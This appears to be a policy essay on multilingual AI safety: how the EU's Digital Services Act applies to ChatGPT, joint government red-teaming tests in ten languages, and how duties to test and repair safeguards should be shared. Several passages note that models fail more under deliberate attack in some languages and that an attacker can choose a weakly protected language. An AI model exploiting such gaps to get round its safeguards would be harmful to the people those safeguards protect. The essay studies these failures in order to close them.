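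These requirements do little for people outside Europe. Companies have to assess only the risks in the EU, so threats against a Tigrayan family in Germany count, but threats against the same family in Ethiopia generally don't. Better Amharic moderation for users in Europe might also help users in Ethiopia if the company used the same filters in both places, but the DSA doesn't require that.

### ChatGPT under the act

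On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. The designation brings stricter duties, which start four months after the Commission notifies the company. PPC Land puts the deadline at the end of December, while Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) puts it in January 2027. As of early December 2026, the duties don't yet apply.

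The category matters because Article 42 requires language figures only from very large online *platforms*. As a search engine, ChatGPT would have to consider linguistic aspects in its risk assessment, but apparently wouldn't have to publish error rates by language. According to the Commission's web page on the DSA, however, search engines must also report the linguistic expertise of their moderators. The page carries a disclaimer that it isn't an interpretation of the law, so the wording of the act is the better guide.

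The reporting rules also fit chatbots badly. The act defines content moderation as action against material that users provide. If ChatGPT gives harmful advice in romanised Bangla, OpenAI's model produced the text, not a user. Refusing to answer a harmless question in Yoruba doesn't remove anything a user has posted. OpenAI could therefore publish a complete report on content moderation that covers neither harmful compliance nor over-refusal.

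The risk assessment fits better, because it covers risks from the design and functioning of the service. OpenAI must complete its first one by the time the duties begin. OpenAI could, for example, test the languages and scripts that its EU users write in most often and report both errors for each, though the act doesn't require this. Since publication follows the audit, outsiders may not see the results until early 2028.

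### Joint tests by public institutes

Some governments have run their own tests, including the ten-language exercise in which models did badly in Japanese and Korean under deliberate attack. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), from Singapore's government AI safety institute (AISI), reports that Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the exercise, which used two open-weight models. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

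The teams sent the models the same requests in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore announces new AI safety initiatives*, the requests covered violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, privacy and deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards. A public body that tested only low-resource languages would have missed the failures in Japanese and Korean.

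The intellectual property results could make a model look safer in Telugu than it is, because of the same problem that led Gaikwad to drop copyright requests from his own test.

The exercise is useful mainly as a method that governments can share. Institutes with speakers of different languages can together check translations and answers better than any one country could alone. But the exercise used translated prompts, and its list of languages has no separate entry for any romanised or mixed variety. If the institutes used Telugu script, as translators normally do, they didn't test the Latin spelling that was most common in the Telugu messages Khullar and colleagues examined.

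Singapore has also tried testing that doesn't start from English prompts. According to the page for *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, its media and technology regulator, IMDA, ran a red-teaming challenge for the Asia-Pacific region with the non-profit Humane Intelligence in November and December 2024. Participants can use local insults, stereotypes and mixtures of languages that a translated list of prompts would leave out. The results are harder to compare between languages, because the participants in each may differ in skill and try different prompts. A regulator could use red-teaming to find local harms, then write paired tests for them to measure how often a model fails in each variety.

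These exercises don't oblige any company to fix what they find or to repeat the tests on its next model. The table shows how they compare with the duties in the DSA as of December 2026:

| Duty or activity | Who bears it | Binding? | Varieties it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the accuracy of automated moderation | Online intermediaries in the EU, except small companies | Yes | No breakdown by language |
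| Report moderators and accuracy by language | Very large platforms | Yes | The EU's 24 official languages |
| Publish terms and conditions in users' languages | Very large platforms and search engines | Yes | Official languages of the EU countries served |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Very large platforms and search engines, with ChatGPT due to join around the new year | Yes | Potentially any variety used in the EU, but none by name |
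| Handle complaints without discrimination | Online platforms in the EU, except small companies | Yes | Any variety, but none by name |
| Joint multilingual testing | Public institutes that choose to take part | No | Ten languages, with no separate mixed or romanised forms |

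## Who should bear which duties

The EU requires platforms to publish error rates only for its official languages. The law therefore leaves open what companies and governments owe most people who write in Hausa, Hinglish or Arabizi. The developer of a closed model should bear the heaviest duties, because it chose the training data and nobody else can change the model. A minimum safety standard for each language would most help the speakers whom safeguards now protect least. Limiting the gap in protection between languages, however, could make a product worse without helping anyone.

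### Grounds for responsibility

A company may owe people better safeguards because it created the risk, profits from it or can reduce it, or because someone can hold the company to account. These reasons can apply to different companies. Suppose a clinic in northern Nigeria runs a Hausa chatbot on a closed American model, and the chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice. The developer trained the model with little Hausa safety data, and only the developer can retrain it. Both the developer and the clinic earn money from the chatbot, but the patient can complain to the clinic far more easily than to a company in California.

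The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) start from who caused the harm. They create no new law, but they set out what every company should do, whatever its size and wherever it operates:

| The company's part in the harm | What it should do |
|---|---|
| It causes the harm | Stop or prevent it, and help put it right |
| It contributes to the harm | Stop contributing, use its leverage to reduce the rest, and help put it right |
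| It has only a link to the harm, through a business partner | Use its leverage or try to gain more, with no duty to provide the remedy itself |

Leverage is the ability to change what another party does. John Ruggie (2016), who wrote the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, explained in a letter that a company linked to an abuse only through a business relationship must still be ready to end that relationship, particularly if the abuse is severe and nothing improves.

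Under the principles, a company's size and resources affect how it meets its responsibility but don't remove it. A small clinic doesn't need a testing department, but it can't ignore the risk. The commentary mentions profit only where outsiders may see a company as complicit because it benefits from someone else's abuse.

The two assessments of Facebook place the company in different categories. BSR found that it was only linked to hate speech and incitement in Myanmar, while Amnesty International found that Meta had contributed to abuses in Ethiopia. If Amnesty is right, Meta owes the victims a remedy. A chatbot developer is closer to the harm than a platform is, because its own model writes the dangerous answer. The principles also cover omissions, so releasing a model in Nigeria without testing it in Hausa could count as contributing to harm. But the principles apply only to harm to human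 rights, which excludes many ordinary mistakes.

### What each party can do

BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* separates the companies that train models from those that build products on them and those that decide where to use the products. A similar division works for safeguards:

| Party | Why it has duties | Duties that fit | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a closed model | Chose the training data, sells access, and alone can change the model | Test, publish and repair | Doesn't know every local use |
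| Local deployer | Chose the model, the users and the purpose | Test its own use, add filters and human help, take complaints | Can't retrain a closed model |
| Publisher of open weights | Chose the training data and when to release | Test and publish before release | Can't recall copies |
| Platform | Earns money from posts and controls filters, ranking and moderators | Employ moderators for the languages in use, hear appeals | Doesn't write the posts |
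| Regulator | Can compel companies and has a duty to protect the public | Set standards, check figures, secure remedies | May lack power over foreign companies |
| Funder | Has money, but usually no part in the harm | Pay for shared data and tests | Can't compel anyone |

One company can hold several of these roles. BSR's *Human Rights GenAI Value Chain Presentation* lists OpenAI as a supplier, a developer and a deployer. When ChatGPT's safeguards fail in Hausa, OpenAI therefore can't shift responsibility to a separate deployer.

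When the roles belong to different companies, each can blame another. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) warns that companies often pass accountability down the chain to small firms that lack the expertise to handle it. It gives the example of Spain's football league, which contested a fine over biometric checks in stadiums by claiming it wasn't responsible for processing the data. A fair division would require the developer to supply results for each language and the deployer to test the model for its own use. If the developer had published the high rate of harmful answers that Akinode and colleagues found for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Yoruba, a clinic that still chose the model for Yoruba speakers would be responsible for that choice. If nobody had published a figure, the developer would bear most of the blame.

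When a developer releases a model's weights, other people gain some of the ability to fix the model, so some of the responsibility shifts to them. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes methods that edit a few of a model's weights, or transplant layers from a safer model, without a full round of training. A local company could use these methods on an open model. If it also trains the model further, it should test the safeguards again before release.

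Governments can act as buyers even where they have little power to regulate. A health ministry could refuse to buy a chatbot unless the seller provides its error rates in patients' languages. The countries where developers are based could do more. According to the United Nations principles, international human rights law generally neither requires nor forbids them to regulate their companies' conduct abroad.

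Unlike the other parties, funders seldom helped cause the problem. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* recommends that they pay for native-speaker data on scams, coercion and grooming, and for community-owned tests that no single vendor controls. But if grants also covered routine testing of commercial products, they would relieve companies of a cost the companies should bear.

### Proposals from Africa and South Asia

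*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposes a five-part plan to base AI policy on human rights, set up an African AI safety institute, teach the public about AI, build tests for more than 25 African languages, and create a yearly African Union forum. The forum would also negotiate with technology companies on behalf of all 55 member states. This may be the most useful part for small languages, because a company would find it harder to ignore 55 countries asking together than Malawi asking alone for tests in Chichewa.

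Segun and colleagues' plan links the language tests to an early-warning system for disinformation and manipulation, so someone would have to extend them to cover harmful compliance and over-refusal. Few governments may be ready to do this. In an index the paper cites, only 11 of 41 African countries showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. The data end in November 2023, so the number has probably risen since.

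Orembo (2026) argues in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* that a transparency report has consequences only where courts, regulators and the press can act on it. She adds that a model can pass every test at a safety institute and still cause harm in a country with different languages and weaker institutions. Few African countries could run a sophisticated testing institute on their own, so she proposes a regional one under the African Union, with civil society groups involved because they often see harm first. Research ICT Africa, the policy research organisation where Orembo works, also had a co-author on the five-part plan. Its *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) likewise points to weak governance and low data literacy as reasons people in African countries are more exposed.

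In India, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) propose a standard card on which developers would list the tests they ran in each language and any sign that the model had already seen the questions in training (*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*). They also want communities to help decide what counts as a failure, instead of only checking translations.

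India's government has also secured promises on this subject from AI companies. According to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*, Indian companies such as Sarvam joined global AI firms in making the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which include strengthening multilingual evaluation. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the commitments as voluntary, so customers can publicly hold a company to them, but a regulator can't fine it for breaking them.

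### Four duties compared

| Duty | What speakers gain | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Publish results by language | Buyers and users can avoid weak models | Nobody may be able to act on the results |
| Meet a minimum standard before offering a language | Protection from the worst products | Companies may withdraw the language |
| Keep the gap between languages below a limit | Pressure to improve neglected languages | A company can comply by making English worse |
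| Pay for native testing and redress | Failures come to light and victims get help | Testers may depend on the company that pays them |

Publishing results is the least demanding of the four duties, yet few developers do it. Uppadhyay and colleagues examined 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and found multilingual safety tests in only four, all from Anthropic or Cohere. A developer could fairly complain that publishing a bad Hausa result makes it look worse than a rival that never tested Hausa, which is a good reason to require results from every developer.

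Developers could also object that the figures will mislead because machine judges are unreliable in languages such as Amharic, and they would be right about many current tests. If they published the number of cases, the script used and who graded the answers, readers could judge how far to trust each figure. Publication might also show attackers which languages to try, and under the United Nations principles, companies should avoid reports that endanger the people affected. The added risk seems small, because anyone with a translation program can already search for languages with weak protection. A company can also publish its error rates without the prompts that got past its safeguards.

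Minimum standards protect people who will never read test results. *Same violence, different answer* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to women who describe coercive control by a partner, proposes that developers show comparable protection in every language in which they market a model. Two of the systems in the study "held the line in every language", which is some evidence that companies could meet such a standard. The result covers one kind of harm in the languages tested, so it doesn't prove that every developer could meet a standard in Twi.

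Redress requires a complaint process that people can use and a remedy that fits the harm. The principles name language, literacy and fear of reprisal among the barriers to complaining, so a Hausa form that users can reach only through an English menu would not be enough. Accepting voice messages would help people who have difficulty reading. Depending on the harm, the company might correct the answer, restore a post, apologise or pay compensation. To keep testing independent, companies could pay into a fund that a regional institute uses to hire testers.

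#### Why a gap limit can level down

Suppose three chatbots have these rates of harmful compliance, and regulators consider two rules:

| Chatbot | English | Hausa | Failures in 1,000 harmful requests per language | Gap of at most 5 points | Error rate of at most 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 10% | 130 | Fails | Passes in English only |
| B | 10% | 10% | 200 | Passes | Fails in both |
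| C | 3% | 6% | 90 | Passes | Passes in both |

The gap rule ranks B above A, although B serves nobody better: it fails 70 more times in English and just as often in Hausa. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. The maximum error rate avoids this problem because the company can sell the chatbot in Hausa only after improving its Hausa results.

Sabadin and colleagues tested two Qwen3Guard models. The larger model's AUC was at least as high as the smaller one's in all eleven languages, but it was no higher for romanised Hindi, so the AUC gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew from 0.20 to 0.29. A limit of 0.25 on that gap would have ruled out the larger model and allowed the smaller one, even though the smaller one was worse overall.

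Gaps between languages still deserve attention. If a company's English error rate fell to 0.5% while its Hausa rate stayed at 6%, it would meet the minimum standard indefinitely, and only the gap would show that it had stopped working on Hausa. A regulator could respond to a large gap by demanding an explanation and a plan to narrow it without making any language worse. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* recommends publishing both the gap and the error rate of the worst-served variety, which would let readers tell A from B. The regulator would also need enough test cases to rule out chance as the cause of the gap.

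Developers have a reason of their own to care about their worst-protected language. An attacker who knows several languages, or has a translation program, can choose that one. A low error rate in English offers little protection against such an attacker if the error rate in Hausa remains at 10%.

### Where evidence stops and values begin

Tests can show that one model fails more often in Hausa than another. They can't show how many failures are acceptable:

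| Decision | What evidence can show | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum error rate | Whether any existing model meets it | How much risk a useful service may carry |
| The balance between the two errors | How many harmless messages a filter blocks for each harmful one it catches | Whether it is worse to silence someone or to leave them unprotected |
| Which languages come first | How many people use each one, and for what | Whether a small community deserves the same spending as a large one |
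| Who pays | Who made the choices, who profits and what testing costs | Whether profit alone creates a duty |

There is strong evidence that good safety results in English don't guarantee good results in other language varieties, and that the choice of model matters a great deal. This evidence supports a duty to test, but the duty to pay for testing also rests on the moral view that people who build and sell a risky product should bear the cost of checking it. Someone who thinks governments should pay for language equality, as they often pay for schools in minority languages, could accept all the test results and still reject that view.

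Developers still need to test each language separately, even if they could help more people by building a better general model. The larger guard models improved in most languages without separate work on each, but only separate tests revealed the two languages that gained little or nothing. General progress may still reduce what a company has to repair after testing.

### What counts as offering a language

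A general-purpose chatbot often answers in languages that its developer never listed as supported. The developer can reasonably say that it didn't plan for Tigrinya, for example, and that the model learned the language from web text. But a user who gets a fluent answer has no reason to suspect that nobody tested the model in that language, and the developer may be earning money from the conversation.

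If duties depended only on the official list, a company could shorten the list and go on serving the same people. If they covered every language a model can produce, the safest course would be to block hundreds of them. It would be better to let the duties grow with what the company does and knows:

| Situation | Reasonable duty |
|---|---|
| The company advertises the language, translates its interface or sells to a local deployer | Meet the full minimum standard and publish the results |
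| The company doesn't promote the language, but knows that many people use it | Test for the most severe harms, and warn users in their own language and script |
| Only a few people use the language | Make no claim of support, accept complaints and act on known dangers |

Regulators would have to set the number of users that counts as "many" and require companies to estimate how many they have. Otherwise a company could avoid the second level by not counting its users.

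Uppadhyay and colleagues argue that supporting a language requires evidence that the system works for its speakers in their own setting. By this standard, a model that only recognises the language doesn't support it.

It is harder to decide what a company owes people who mix languages. A company that supports Hindi and English may see Hinglish as a third variety that it never promised to support. It has a point on technical grounds, since good results in two languages don't guarantee good results in a mixture of them. Ten supported languages make 45 possible pairs, most of which few people mix.

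A company that sells a Hindi service in India can't expect its customers to keep their languages apart. The August review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, describes code-switching as a normal way of communicating in African settings, and the same is true of Hinglish in India. The company should test the mixtures and spellings that its users commonly type, or state clearly that it has tested only Devanagari. The case for testing romanised Hindi is even stronger than for Hinglish, because it is the same language in other letters. Kabir and colleagues' results for Bangla suggest that romanised Hindi also carries the greater risk.

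### Objections and replies

Companies might respond to minimum standards by withdrawing support for small languages. Segun and colleagues already worry that commercial value will decide which African languages get attention, and a costly standard could make this worse. For someone with no doctor nearby, an imperfect chatbot may be better than none. Under the United Nations principles, companies should similarly consider the harm that ending a business relationship could do. Regulators could phase the standard in, apply it first to dangerous uses, and let a company keep low-risk functions such as translation while it improves the rest. Public money could help support languages that bring in almost no revenue. Companies would still withdraw some services, and in some cases they should, for example if a medical chatbot often gave dangerous doses.

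Nobody can test thousands of varieties equally well. With 200 harmful and 200 harmless cases per language, testing the 8,168 languages that Massoud and Ahmadi scored would take about 3.3 million cases, not counting mixed forms. Testing the 25 African languages in Segun and colleagues' plan would take 10,000. Under the principles, a company that can't address everything at once should start with the most severe harms and those that would become irreversible if it waited. A language that many people use to ask about medicines would therefore come before one that a few people use for jokes. Uppadhyay and colleagues add that tests that reflect local life can't be identical everywhere, so regulators will have to accept less exact comparisons between languages.

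A standard that counted only missed harm would likely lead to filters that silence the people they are meant to protect, because a company could pass by blocking nearly everything in Hausa. The standard therefore has to limit both missed harm and wrongly blocked speech at the same cut-off. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* also recommends sending uncertain cases in poorly served languages to reviewers who speak them, instead of relying on the filter alone. This costs more, and companies without such reviewers would have to hire them.

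The privacy objection is harder to answer. A filter that reads whole conversations may catch more grooming, but it exposes far more private speech to analysis. Segun and colleagues describe fears in Zimbabwe and Uganda that governments will use facial recognition against their opponents, and governments could use a filter that understood every local language in the same way. Much of the work doesn't require access to private messages, because paid speakers can write test cases and users can choose to report a conversation. A company could also run a filter on the user's phone without sending the messages anywhere. But some grooming will go unnoticed unless a person or a filter reads the conversation, and societies will disagree about whether that protection is worth the intrusion.

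Governments may also define harm to suit themselves. *BabelSafe* (2026) takes its definitions from 17 regional regulatory sources, so the test is relevant to local law but also includes any faults in that law. Operators can write their own rules for some of the guard models that Abdullahi and colleagues tested, so the same software could block incitement or criticism of a president. Segun and colleagues report that Nigeria's government sought access to Twitter's systems in 2022 to delete posts it considered inappropriate or hostile to it.

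If companies wrote the definitions, the power would only move to people Nigerians can't vote out. A binding standard could instead cover a short list of severe harms, such as incitement to violence and help with child abuse, and require companies to publish their full rules. When national law conflicts with human rights, the principles ask companies to respect those rights as far as they can and be able to show how they tried. This gives a company grounds to resist an order, though its staff may face arrest if it does.

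Finally, nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, and no duty on the publisher will stop a determined person from running it privately and removing its safeguards. But most people will use the model through a company that hosts it or builds a product on it, and regulators can reach many of those companies. The publisher can still test the model before release and list the languages in which its safeguards failed. Open weights can also help neglected languages, because the repair that Aziz and colleagues tested needs access to a model's activations. A university in Kano could try it on an open model but would have to ask the developer of a closed one.
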